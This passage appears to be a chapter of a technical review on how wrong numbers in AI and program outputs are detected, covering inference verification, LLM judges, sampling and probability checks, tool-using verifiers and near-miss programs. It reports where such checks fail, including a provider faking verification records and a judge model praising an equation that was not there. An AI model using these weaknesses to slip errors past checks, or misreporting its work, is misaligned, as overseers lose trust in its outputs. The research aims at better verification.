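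Shared errors make the check weaker but raise the agreement rate. The models disagree on about 4% of quantities when their errors are independent, but on only 1% with the shared errors. A team that sees 99% agreement could easily conclude that both models are accurate. To test that conclusion, it has to compare a sample of the matching answers with the correct values.

Two runs of the same model are likely to share many errors, and so are two models with similar training. Even two programs with completely different code will produce the same wrong total if both developers work from a document with the wrong tax rate.

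Checking against a different source is often more helpful than using a different model. The company's purchase order may show that it ordered 12 items, and the warehouse may have recorded 12 on delivery. Either record would expose the error in copy D, even if both models misread a smudged 12 as 21. Either would also catch a mistake the supplier made on the invoice, which can't be found by comparing the output with the paper invoice.

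### Verifying that the model ran correctly

A customer may also want to know whether an AI provider ran the promised model with the promised settings. A provider could save money by storing the model's weights with fewer bits, or a software bug could make the model choose the wrong tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect such problems by comparing the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose.

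Running the model again isn't enough to check an output, because small differences in rounding can change the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most probable token. Their method, Token-DiFR, feeds the provider's whole output through the trusted copy and examines each token in its original context.

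Models often choose tokens partly at random. In the sampling method that the researchers studied, the software computes a score for each possible token i:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, g_i is random noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The software chooses the token with the highest z_i. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same noise, and more than 98% of their tokens match. The DiFR score is the highest z_i minus the z_i of the token that the provider returned, so it is zero when the two tokens match.

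Suppose the model gives the quantity 12 a score of 5.0 and the quantity 21 a score of 4.6. The noise adds 0.2 to the first and 1.1 to the second, so the totals are 5.2 and 5.7, and the model writes 21. The verifier repeats the calculation and gives 21 a perfect DiFR score of zero, while the correct quantity, 12, would score 0.5. The method therefore confirms that the model produced 21, but it doesn't check that number against the invoice.

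DiFR can still help catch wrong values caused by a faulty system. The researchers simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random from the model's top choices, ignoring their probabilities. This could easily put a wrong digit in an invoice. The standard score detected the bug in Llama 3.1 8B from modest batches of tokens, but failed with Qwen3-30B-A3B when the bug picked between only the top two choices. Scoring rules that gave more weight to rare, large differences solved this. DiFR also recognised a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

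Detecting a subtle problem can require 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the result applies to the whole batch. If someone changes one digit after the model has written it, that token might score 10, which adds only 0.002 to the average over 5,000 tokens. Later tokens may still match, because the verifier processes them with the changed digit in context.

Another version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect some faults from a few tokens. But matching records don't prove that the model generated the text, because a dishonest provider could write 153.54 itself, run the finished text through the correct model and return the resulting records. Both versions require access to the model's weights, so customers can't use them to check a closed model.

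## Language models as checkers of numbers

Source matching and recomputation only work when a program can tell which numbers belong together. It often can't do this in a long derivation or a scanned delivery note with an unfamiliar layout. A language model can read both, and can give a reason for flagging a number. The table shows four ways to use a language model as a detector.

| Method | What gives a wrong number away | When nothing does |
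|---|---|---|
| Judging a finished answer | A conflict with the source, the reasoning or the judge's own answer | The judge makes the same mistake or has nothing to compare the number with |
| Checking each step | A false equation or an unexplained number | Every step is correct, but the input or the plan is wrong |
| Comparing repeated samples | Different answers to the same question | The model repeats its mistake |
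| Reading token probabilities | A low probability for the tokens the model wrote | The model was confident |

All four methods can miss the error in copy D. Its arithmetic is correct for a quantity of 21, so neither a check of the steps nor a judge that doesn't see the paper invoice has anything to detect. If a smudge on the paper makes the model read 21 every time, repeated samples agree and the token probabilities are high.

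### Judging mathematical solutions

Researchers often let a model attempt a mathematics problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt reaches the right answer. This also counts lucky guesses, so a newer metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a judge approves its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* tested whether such judges notice wrong numbers. The researchers took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models and made four damaged copies of each:

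- A near-miss value replaces one number in the middle of the reasoning. The final answer stays correct.
- The last quarter of the reasoning is missing. The correct final answer follows on a new line, which leaves a visible seam.
- A near-miss value replaces the final answer. The reasoning stays correct.
- The same wrong value replaces the final answer and every occurrence of it in the reasoning.

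The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and R1-distill, the 8-billion-parameter model that the metric's inventors used. They were prompted to check the calculations step by step and to report errors even if the final answer was correct. Each judge gave three verdicts on each text and accepted it if approvals outnumbered rejections.

| Version | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
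|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning missing | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong final answer, also in the reasoning | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the reasoning made no measurable difference to the rejection rate. If everything a judge didn't accept counts as a rejection, the detection rates for this error were 7%, 2% and 8%. Rejecting solutions at random could do as well, since the false alarm rates on unchanged solutions were 7%, 2% and 10%.

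The researchers didn't check by hand whether later steps used the changed number, so it may not have mattered, and a lenient reader might forgive a slip that leaves the answer correct. But the prompt had asked the judges to look for exactly this kind of error. The solutions were also long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, but the judges did no better on the fifth set, where the median was 3,700 tokens.

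Removing a quarter of each solution reduced acceptance by only 8, 6 and 3 percentage points, although the gap was visible. These results also show that a truncation test is a poor guide to how well a model detects value errors. V4-Flash rejected 15% of the truncated solutions, 7% of those with a wrong number in the reasoning and 82% of those with a wrong final answer.

#### What the consistent wrong answer isolates

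A judge can reject a wrong final answer because it solves the problem itself and gets a different result, or because the reasoning it reads leads to a different number. If the reasoning has been altered to contain the same wrong value as the answer, the judge must rely mostly on solving the problem itself.

A judge that checked the mathematics should reject these copies at least as often, since they contain more errors. But Qwen3.6's acceptance rate rose from 34% to 54% and V4-Flash's from 18% to 25%. R1-distill's rate fell from 71% to 62%, although it still accepted most wrong answers of both kinds.

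The researchers conclude that agreement between reasoning and answer mostly determines the verdicts of V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. That fits Qwen3.6 well but seems too strong for V4-Flash, which still rejected 75% of the consistent copies. V4-Flash had missed contradictions in the middle of the reasoning, so it more likely rejected these copies because it had solved the problem itself. Solving the problem doesn't help it catch a wrong number in the reasoning when the final answer is correct.

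Small errors were the hardest to catch. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the consistent wrong answers that were within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those that were more than double it. V4-Flash accepted 34% and 9%, respectively.

A stricter voting rule, which accepts a solution only if all three verdicts are approvals, catches more wrong final answers. Under this rule, V4-Flash accepted only 6% of them and Qwen3.6 only 8%. Their false alarm rates rose to 11% and 19%, partly because the rule counts a missing verdict as a rejection. Neither judge became better at distinguishing solutions with a wrong number in the reasoning from unchanged solutions.

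The judge's leniency also affects the metric. With 64 attempts per problem, a problem loses credit only if the judge rejects every correct attempt. Adding the judge lowered scores by 19.7 points on average for the older Qwen2.5 models, but by 4.1 points for newer models. The newer models may reason better, but the smaller drop can't establish that when the judge overlooks wrong numbers in the reasoning.

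### What stronger judges change

None of those judges was among the leading models of 2026. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on school and competition mathematics. Every model rejected at least 97.4% of solutions with a wrong answer and accepted at least 90.5% of sound solutions, which is a good reason to use a judge on final answers. The wrong solutions came from another language model and were not limited to near-miss values, so the detection rate might be lower for subtler errors.

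The models did much worse when the answer was correct but the reasoning was flawed. OpenAI's o1 recognised 25% of these solutions as flawed, GPT-5 recognised 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, recognised 83%. In one example, a solution stated without any working that a collection of 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, contains 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and said it included an equation that wasn't there.

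The flaws were missing premises, missing steps, steps in the wrong order and circular arguments, so the 83% is not a detection rate for wrong numbers. Some flaws are also debatable. All nine models did poorly on missing steps, and the human participants were close to chance on them. But experiments on open models suggest that the final answer does influence the verdict. Replacing a model's internal representation of a valid answer with that of an invalid one often changed its verdict.

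Business records are easier to judge in one respect, because a judge can check each field separately. *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) compared judges that scored every field in one call with judges that made a separate call for each field. Separate calls found wrong fields more reliably but cost more. Cleanlab published the benchmark to promote its own scoring product, which came first in every comparison. The difference between the two kinds of judge is less suspect, because Cleanlab was selling neither. All the judges ran on GPT-4.1 mini, even when they scored the outputs of stronger models, so the benchmark probably underrates stronger judges.

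### When a test measures position

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that models are also swayed towards the final answer when they read a worked solution and then answer the question themselves. One experiment combined correct or corrupted reasoning with a right or wrong last line, such as "The answer is 24". The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer, with 300 problems for each combination.

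| | Right answer in the last line | Wrong answer in the last line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100% | 40% |
| **Corrupted reasoning** | 95% | 2% |

The last line mattered far more than the reasoning. This can distort tests in which researchers corrupt one part of a solution to see how much the model relies on it. In ordinary solutions to grade-school problems, corrupting the last third reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. After Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, which suggests that the first test had mainly measured where the answer appeared rather than which steps contained the important calculations.

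The effect depends strongly on the model. In a test with correct reasoning and a wrong last line, two models with about 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 98% and 100% of cases, Phi-4 (14 billion) in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%. Today's leading models may therefore be much less prone to the effect when they answer questions, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a correct answer can still sway them when they act as judges.

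To control for position, Garcia recommends corrupting every position in turn, recording where the answer appears, and asking the question without any solution to see whether the model needs one. For JSON records, a tester can also change the order of the fields. If a judge catches a wrong total when it comes last but misses it when it comes first, position is affecting the result.

### Checking the steps

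Step-by-step checking seems to avoid bias from the final answer, because each equation is either true or false. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested how well this works without a reference answer or a judge model. LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, correctly answered 27.8% of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Software extracted every equation from the model's reasoning and checked each one with a computer algebra system.

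Only 32.9% of the failed first attempts contained a false equation that the software could locate. In the other 67.1%, every equation was true. One problem said that a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The correct income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18. The model wrote:

16 × 3 = 48
48 − 3 = 45
45 − 4 = 41
2 × 41 = 82

The mistake is multiplying 16 by 3, which the problem gives no reason to do. An arithmetic check can't reveal this, because it tests only whether each equation's result follows from its numbers and operations, and 16 × 3 is 48. To find a wrong plan, the checker also has to compare the operations with the question. An invoice program that subtracts a discount after tax instead of before it has the same kind of error.

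Hegde's detector also looked for unused quantities, unexplained numbers and signs that the model had never computed what the question asked. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, was 0.741. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector did worse than chance on wrong plans, flagging 12% of them compared with 18.3% of correct solutions.

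#### Changing the question

A second check turned the model's reasoning into a small program and ran it with one number changed. In the egg problem, raising the price from $2 to $5 made the program return 5 × 41, or 205. When Hegde asked the model the same question with the new price, it answered 450. Hegde counted the mismatch as a rejection because the written steps didn't predict the model's behaviour.

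On the 847 solutions where this check was possible, it rejected 83.6% of the wrong ones but also 45.5% of the correct ones. Many of these false alarms happened because the model got the changed question wrong. Acceptance was more informative than rejection, since 60.6% of accepted solutions were correct, compared with 31.6% of all 847. A stronger model might cause fewer false alarms. But if the model applied the same wrong plan to both questions, the prediction would match and the check would accept the error.

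#### When a flag is worth acting on

Catching an error helps only if the next step can correct it. Suppose a detector flags N outputs, a share π of them are wrong, and a second attempt replaces each one. If R is the share of flagged wrong outputs that the second attempt repairs, and D the share of flagged correct outputs that it spoils, the number of correct outputs changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

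Retrying flagged answers increases the number of correct ones only if π, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is greater than D/(R + D). Here R is the share of wrong flagged answers that a new attempt repairs, and D is the share of correct flagged answers that it spoils. Hegde's first detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. New attempts repaired 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 correct ones, for a net gain of 8. The detector's π was 87.6%, slightly above the break-even value of 85.9%.

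These rates come from a weak model, and other remedies can have very different rates. If a clerk with the paper invoice repairs 95% of the wrong records and spoils 2% of the correct ones, the break-even value is about 2%, and the main drawback is the clerk's time.

### Comparing repeated samples

When a model chooses tokens partly at random, a developer can ask the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. This works if no single answer is very likely. If the model writes a particular wrong value half the time, five further samples will all repeat it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if it writes that value 95% of the time, all five will repeat it in 77% of cases. A correct value that the model writes 95% of the time produces the same pattern, so the developer can't distinguish the two from the samples alone.

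*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detection weakens on self-consistent errors, defined as those where 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Larger models made fewer of the other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

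More recent models also repeat their errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to read sequences of eight colours from images. When two runs of GPT-5.4 both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time. Across six models, this share ranged from 41.7% to 74.3%. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this agreement.

High agreement among a model's samples can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites Ding's study of graduate-level science questions, in which the answer was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on it. The figure is rough because students collected the runs without recording the exact model versions.

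The best comparison for invoices that is independent of Cleanlab is Kumar's *Beyond Logprobs* (2026). Kumar works for Perfios, a software company, and was testing his own alternative, so he had an interest in the result. He had GPT-4o extract fields from real invoices and tested the detectors on 267 of those fields, about 27% of which were wrong. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.744. The fields included names and addresses as well as amounts, and Kumar gives no separate figure for numbers.

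A second model may not repeat the first one's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that Ding found confident errors recurring across models from different providers.

### Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities measure the same uncertainty without extra samples. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the probability of 21 is the probability of a 2 multiplied by the probability that a 1 follows it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) computes the probabilities of two-digit answers this way. It counts a single 2 as an answer only if the model stops there, since 2 is also the start of 20.

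Averaging character probabilities over a longer number can hide a doubtful digit. Suppose a model writes 153.54 one character at a time, giving the wrong 3 a probability of 0.5 and the other five characters 0.99 each. The product is 0.48, but the geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.8, a rule that flags low values would flag this number if it used the product, but not if it used the geometric mean. Using the lowest single probability, here 0.5, would also flag it.

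Schema enforcement can distort the probabilities too. In the example of the stained invoice, the model gave the digit 1 a probability of 6%, but this rose to 60% when the schema ruled out `null`. *Native Association* (2026) describes a system that reads players' shirt numbers and avoids this distortion by running the finished text through the model again without the schema's restrictions. The detector then uses the unrestricted probability, which would be 6% for the invoice.

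A model may be confident and wrong even with the right calculation. In Kumar's test, the average log-probability of a value's tokens had an AUROC of 0.705, slightly below that of agreement among samples. Asking GPT-4o to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 gave an AUROC of 0.692. With a cut-off of 0.5, both methods accepted every field and so detected no errors. According to Kumar, this happens because a model can copy misrecognised text from a bad scan with high confidence.

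The probabilities may still contain information that the average leaves out. When Kumar trained a classifier on several statistics, including the lowest probability and how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives, the AUROC rose to 0.880. The classifier also used the field type and a second reading of the document, so the gain doesn't come from the statistics alone. Adding legibility and agreement between the two readings raised the AUROC to 0.928. The test included about 71 wrong fields, so small differences between methods mean little.

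Reasoning before the answer can make the probabilities less useful. Once a model has written a quantity of 21, the wrong subtotal of 169.95 follows from it and may have a high probability. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues that found written reasoning raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. Some providers don't reveal the probabilities. Goh and Mueller couldn't get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when they ran their benchmark.

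### Giving the checker tools

Tools can remove some of a judge's main weaknesses. A calculator can do the judge's arithmetic, and a search tool lets the judge look for the quantity in the source. But these tools help only if the judge uses them and they return correct results.

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested what happens when a tool returns a plausible wrong result. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 mathematics problems with calculators and equation solvers. In half of the trials, hidden software was set to replace one tool result. For example, an agent that evaluated 2x² − 2 at x = 3 received 88/5 instead of 16. The wrong result reached the agent in only 221 of the 248 trials assigned one, because in the other 27 the agent never called the tool whose result was to be replaced.

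The researchers compared four policies. In the first, the agent had no separate verification step. In the second, the software required it to review its work before submitting a final answer. In the third, it could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, and in the fourth, it could call a tool that checked the result by a different method. The table shows the share of correct final answers in the 220 corrupted trials that they could grade.

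| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Required review | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

The optional checks helped little because the agents seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the other verification tool in 19 of 55. Their final answers were correct in 25 of those 26 trials, but they may have asked for help mainly when the error was obvious. The result supports requiring verification, but it doesn't show which kind of verifier is best.

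The required review caused few false alarms. Each model flagged a correct tool result as wrong in 1 of 31 clean trials (3.2%), and neither did so under the optional policies. With so few trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Neither false alarm led to a wrong final answer.

The perfect scores probably overstate how well a review would work in practice. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and only one result per trial was wrong. In 11 of the 55 trials with a required review, the agent repeated the same call and received the correct value, whereas a calculator with a permanent bug would have returned the same wrong number.

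A different calculation can also expose a permanent bug. When Haiku used a tool to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0, the tool returned only 8. Haiku wrote that such equations usually have two solutions, factored the expression into (x − 3)(x − 8), and confirmed both 3 and 8 by substituting them into the equation.

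## Near-miss programs as a proxy for wrong values

A program can also produce a wrong total, for example because it uses a tax rate of 0.21 instead of 0.20. Researchers need many such programs to measure how well a detector catches them, and they often use near-miss programs, which pass most or all of their tests but fail on at least one known input. A detector can't reject these programs by checking form, because they run and return output of the right type.

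Near-miss programs are only a proxy for wrong values, because most of those that researchers have collected are attempts at contest puzzles. A company that lets a model copy invoices or write billing software wants to know whether its checks catch misread quantities and wrong tax rates.

### Where near-miss programs come from

Programming contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder run each submission on hidden tests and reject it if it fails any of them. A submission that passes 16 tests and fails the 17th is a near-miss program. The sites also accept some wrong submissions because no test exposes the error. These are harder for a detector to catch, but someone has to discover that they are wrong before they can be used to test one.

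A tester who already has a correct program can make wrong ones by changing a small part of it. The results are *mutants*. Here is the invoice program with the correct tax rate:

```python
TAX_RATE = 0.20

def total(lines):
    subtotal = sum(q * p for q, p in lines)
    return round(subtotal * (1 + TAX_RATE), 2)
```

The table shows four mutants and what each returns for the example invoice, whose correct total is 155.34.

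| Change | Total returned |
|---|---|
| Tax rate 0.20 → 0.21 | 156.63 |
| `1 + TAX_RATE` → `1 - TAX_RATE` | 103.56 |
| `q * p` → `q + p` | 58.38 |
| Rounding to 2 decimals → 3 decimals | 155.34 |

A test with this invoice catches every mutant except the one with the rounding change, because 20% tax on 129.45 is exactly 25.89. On a subtotal of 129.46, that mutant returns 155.352 instead of 155.35. Other changes, such as writing `p * q` for `q * p`, make no difference on any input. The tester has to remove these *equivalent mutants* because a detector is right to accept them.

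Whether a program counts as a near miss depends on the tests as well as the program. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, trained a language model to write both programs and tests. For one task, counting the sequences of N positive integers whose product is M, the model wrote 16 programs, of which 8 were wrong. All 8 passed a test with N = 1 and M = 1, where the only sequence is a single 1, so a tester with only that test would count all 8 as near misses. Only one of them passed a test with N = 3 and M = 12, where the answer is 18, so a tester using both tests would count one near miss.

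### Two meanings of "near"

A program can be nearly right because it rarely fails, or because its answers are always close. Suppose program P1 returns double the correct total on 1% of invoices and is right on the rest, while program P2 returns totals that are 1% too high on every invoice.

Let f be the share of inputs on which a program's error is larger than the tests tolerate. If a tester picks n inputs independently and at random, the program passes all n tests with probability

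(1 − f)^n

With exact comparison, f is 0.01 for P1, so P1 has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of passing 50 tests. The tester would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of catching the error. P2 has an f of 1, so it fails the first test.

If the tests accept deviations of up to 2%, f falls to 0 for P2, so P2 passes every test. P1 still has a 61% chance of passing 50 tests, because doubling a total exceeds either tolerance.

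| Check | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random tests with exact comparison | 39% chance of catching it | always catches it |
| 50 random tests with a 2% tolerance | 39% chance of catching it | never catches it |
| Comparing every invoice in use with its purchase order, with a 10% tolerance | catches every wrong total | never catches it |

A tester who used only programs like P1 would prefer the purchase-order check to the 50 exact tests, and one who used only programs like P2 would prefer the exact tests. The detection rate for one kind of program is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for the other.

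The earlier invoice programs include one of each kind. The version with braces inside `sum` resembles P1 because it fails only when two line amounts are equal. The version with the 0.21 tax rate resembles P2 because it makes every total about 0.8% too high.

Contests that compare outputs exactly reject programs like P2 at the first test, so their near misses are mostly programs like P1, which fail only on rare inputs. But a copying error such as 153.54 for 155.34 is a near miss in value, only 1.2% off. A detector that does well on contest programs can find rare failing inputs but may still overlook a total that is slightly wrong.

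Testers can classify near misses by running each wrong program and a correct one on the same few thousand random inputs. The share of inputs on which the outputs differ measures how often the program fails, and the sizes of the differences measure how far off it is. Some programs will make small errors on a few inputs, and these are the hardest to catch.

### Wrong programs that AtCoder accepted

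Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, searched for wrong programs among submissions that AtCoder had accepted. They chose 106 medium-difficulty problems and, for each one, took the first 200 accepted C++ submissions that compiled, or all of them if there were fewer. This gave 20,375 programs, 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions for those problems.

Coding agents, which are language models that can write files and run programs, wrote the test inputs. Each agent received a problem and one accepted solution, and had to write up to 50 inputs that would expose subtly wrong programs. It never saw the submissions under test or AtCoder's own tests. The expected output for each input was the majority output of eight accepted submissions to that problem, and separate software checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules.

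The researchers then removed doubtful cases. The table shows how many programs remained after each step for one agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

| Step | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Programs that failed on Codex's inputs but gave no wrong answer or crash on AtCoder's tests | 746 |
| Remove programs that AtCoder's tests rejected as too slow | 736 |
| Remove failures that did not recur | 729 |
| Remove programs that a larger vote supported | 604 |
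| Remove harmless rounding differences | 589 |

The larger vote used 80 accepted submissions per problem instead of the original eight. It showed that 125 of the 729 repeatable failures (17%) were false alarms. Of these, 123 came from a single problem where the original eight had given the wrong expected output.

The final 589 programs make up 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 printed a wrong answer, and the other 44 crashed, which is not a value error. Two programs, for example, printed wrong answers that look normal. One included a value that the problem excluded and printed 3 instead of 2 for the input 3. The other, which looked for repeated text, missed the repeat in "aa" and printed 0 instead of 1.

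Four other agents repeated the search, and the five found between 514 and 597 wrong programs each. Together they found 906, or 4.4% of the sample. Codex, one of the better agents, found only 65% of these, so there are probably more that none of them found. The researchers also dropped 1,094 candidates because all their failing inputs broke the problem's rules, and didn't search for legal inputs on which those programs might fail. So 906 is a minimum for this sample, which is too selective to give a rate for AtCoder as a whole.

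Contestants also often make the same mistake on the same problem, so these programs contain fewer than 589 or 906 independent errors. Grouping Codex's 589 programs by problem and type of bug gives 224 groups. A detector that recognises one common mistake could get credit for many programs.

The types of bug suggest that most of these programs resemble P1. A language model labelled 97 of the 589 programs as missing a special case, 64 as off by one, 62 as integer overflow (a number too large for its storage) and only 23 as precision errors. A missing special case or an overflow would normally affect only some inputs. The labels are rough, since a second model agreed with only 43% of a sample.

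### A bug that 16 tests missed

One of Nunez and Najafirad's examples shows how a program can pass many different tests and still be wrong. The task involves two lists of numbers, A and B, and six operations. A user can change a number in either list, ask for the smallest number in part of either list, copy B into A, or copy A into B. To copy B into A, a model-written Python program used the first of these lines instead of the second:

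```python
A = B       # A and B are now two names for one list
A = B[:]    # A is now a separate copy of B
```

Suppose A is [12, 3, 7] and B is [9, 8, 6]. After B is copied into A, both lists should be [9, 8, 6], and they are, even in the wrong program. The user then changes the first number in A to 2. This should leave B unchanged, but the wrong program has only one list, so B also becomes [2, 8, 6]. When the user asks for the smallest number in B, the program prints 2 instead of 6.

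The error appears only when the user copies a list, changes one of the two lists, and then asks about the other. Even then, the answer may be right by luck. If the user had changed the first number in A to 20, the smallest number in B would have been 6 in both programs.

The program passed all 16 tests that the researchers' method selected, but failed 4 of the 8 reference tests that came with the problem. The 16 tests used short lists of operations and never combined the three necessary steps. Repetition among them does not explain the different results, because their inputs differed and no two rejected the same set of candidate programs.

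Random short lists would probably have missed it too. If all six operations are equally likely, a list of three has the right sequence with probability 2/6 × 2/6 × 1/6, or about 1.9%. The chance that at least one of 16 such lists contains it is about 26%, and the change must also affect the smallest number for the test to catch the bug. The bug has many more chances to appear in longer lists, so lengthening the tests can help more than adding short ones.

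Across the problems that Nunez and Najafirad held back from training, 86.8% of programs that passed all 16 selected tests also passed the reference tests, and the other 13.2% were near misses.

#### A similar bug in a larger program

Coding agents make similar mistakes in larger software projects. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined code changes that agents made on five benchmarks. One task was to let users of a small programming language assign values to a list in reverse order. The agent's code copied the values one at a time, directly into the target list.

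This works when the values come from a different list, as they did in all the benchmark's tests of reverse assignment. But suppose a list containing 1, 2, 3 is assigned to itself in reverse. The code first copies the 1 into the last place, which overwrites the 3. When it later copies the last value into the first place, that value is 1, so the result is 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1.

Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 changes that had passed benchmark tests violated a requirement of the task. This rate is much higher than the AtCoder audit's, but the tasks were larger and had more requirements. Many of those requirements did not involve numbers, so the figure is not a rate of value errors. It does show that many of the programs that pass a benchmark can be near misses.

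### Finding an input that breaks a program

When a judge model rejects a near-miss program, it may have found the bug or simply guessed. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark that makes guessing much harder. The model is given a problem and a wrong program, and must write code that prints a *counterexample*, an input on which the program fails. Software then checks that the input obeys the problem's rules and that the wrong program's output differs from a correct program's.

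The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. They started with recent Codeforces problems and removed the easiest ones and any that accept several answers. For each of the remaining 403 problems, they picked one wrong submission, giving priority first to submissions that had passed all the problem setters' tests before another contestant found a counterexample, and then to those that had passed many tests.

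They removed another 58 submissions because random inputs exposed the error within a minute. They also removed 21 in which the contestant had deliberately added code that gave a wrong answer only when an unlikely number appeared in the input, perhaps to trick other contestants into trying to break the program. The remaining 324 wrong programs had passed a median of 17 tests.

OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, found counterexamples for 8.6% of the near-miss programs. Three worked examples raised this to 8.9%, and showing it a correct solution raised it to 9.3%. Letting it run code up to ten times didn't help. From its contest rating, the researchers estimated that it could solve about 49% of the problems these programs were meant to solve, but they didn't test this.

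These results are from early 2025, and today's models are much stronger. The results also don't give a detection rate, because a model may correctly suspect that a program is wrong without being able to find an input that makes it fail.

Xie and colleagues have more recent results on an easier task. Their five agents, which used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, also wrote inputs to test 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected as wrong. Without seeing these programs, each agent wrote inputs that exposed 92–93% of them. These results can't be compared directly with the 9%, because Sinha and colleagues had removed programs that random inputs could break. In Xie and colleagues' test, random inputs exposed 83% of the programs.

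### The case for using mutants

The theoretical case for mutants rests on two hypotheses that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in 1978. According to the *competent programmer hypothesis*, programmers usually write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes resemble small changes to a correct program. According to the *coupling hypothesis*, tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones, because complicated faults are combinations of simple ones.

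For example, suppose the invoice program uses the wrong tax rate and the wrong rounding. The test on the example invoice fails when only the rate is wrong, and it also fails when both are wrong. Tests miss a combination of faults when the faults cancel each other out on the tested inputs. If the two hypotheses hold, a tester can evaluate a test suite on thousands of easily generated mutants instead of waiting for real faults.

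Just and colleagues (2014) compared mutants with real faults that developers had fixed in open-source Java programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code each suite ran. This is good evidence for using mutants to compare test suites, although some real faults had no corresponding mutant. It is weaker evidence for using them to estimate a detection rate, because a suite can catch more mutants and more real faults than other suites but still catch a very different proportion of each.

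#### Faults in model-written code

People wrote the faults in that study, and models may not be competent programmers in the same sense. In Adikari and Herath's study, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that calculated each answer from the puzzle's number alone, and no small change would correct it.

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary failures in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*. They asked GPT-4o, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder to reproduce 212 small changes that developers had made to eight open-source C projects. Where the researchers could run a project's tests, 72–87% of the models' changes passed, depending on the model. The main reasons for failure were partial fixes, empty answers, changes to the wrong thing and the deletion of unrelated code.

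In one task, a function returned the wrong element from a queue because it used the position `index` instead of `p`. The developer fixed it by changing that one name, so the human mistake looked just like a mutant. GPT-4o changed how the program calculated `p`, removed three variables and used a name that didn't exist, so its version didn't compile. A mutation tool that makes one change at a time is unlikely to produce anything similar.

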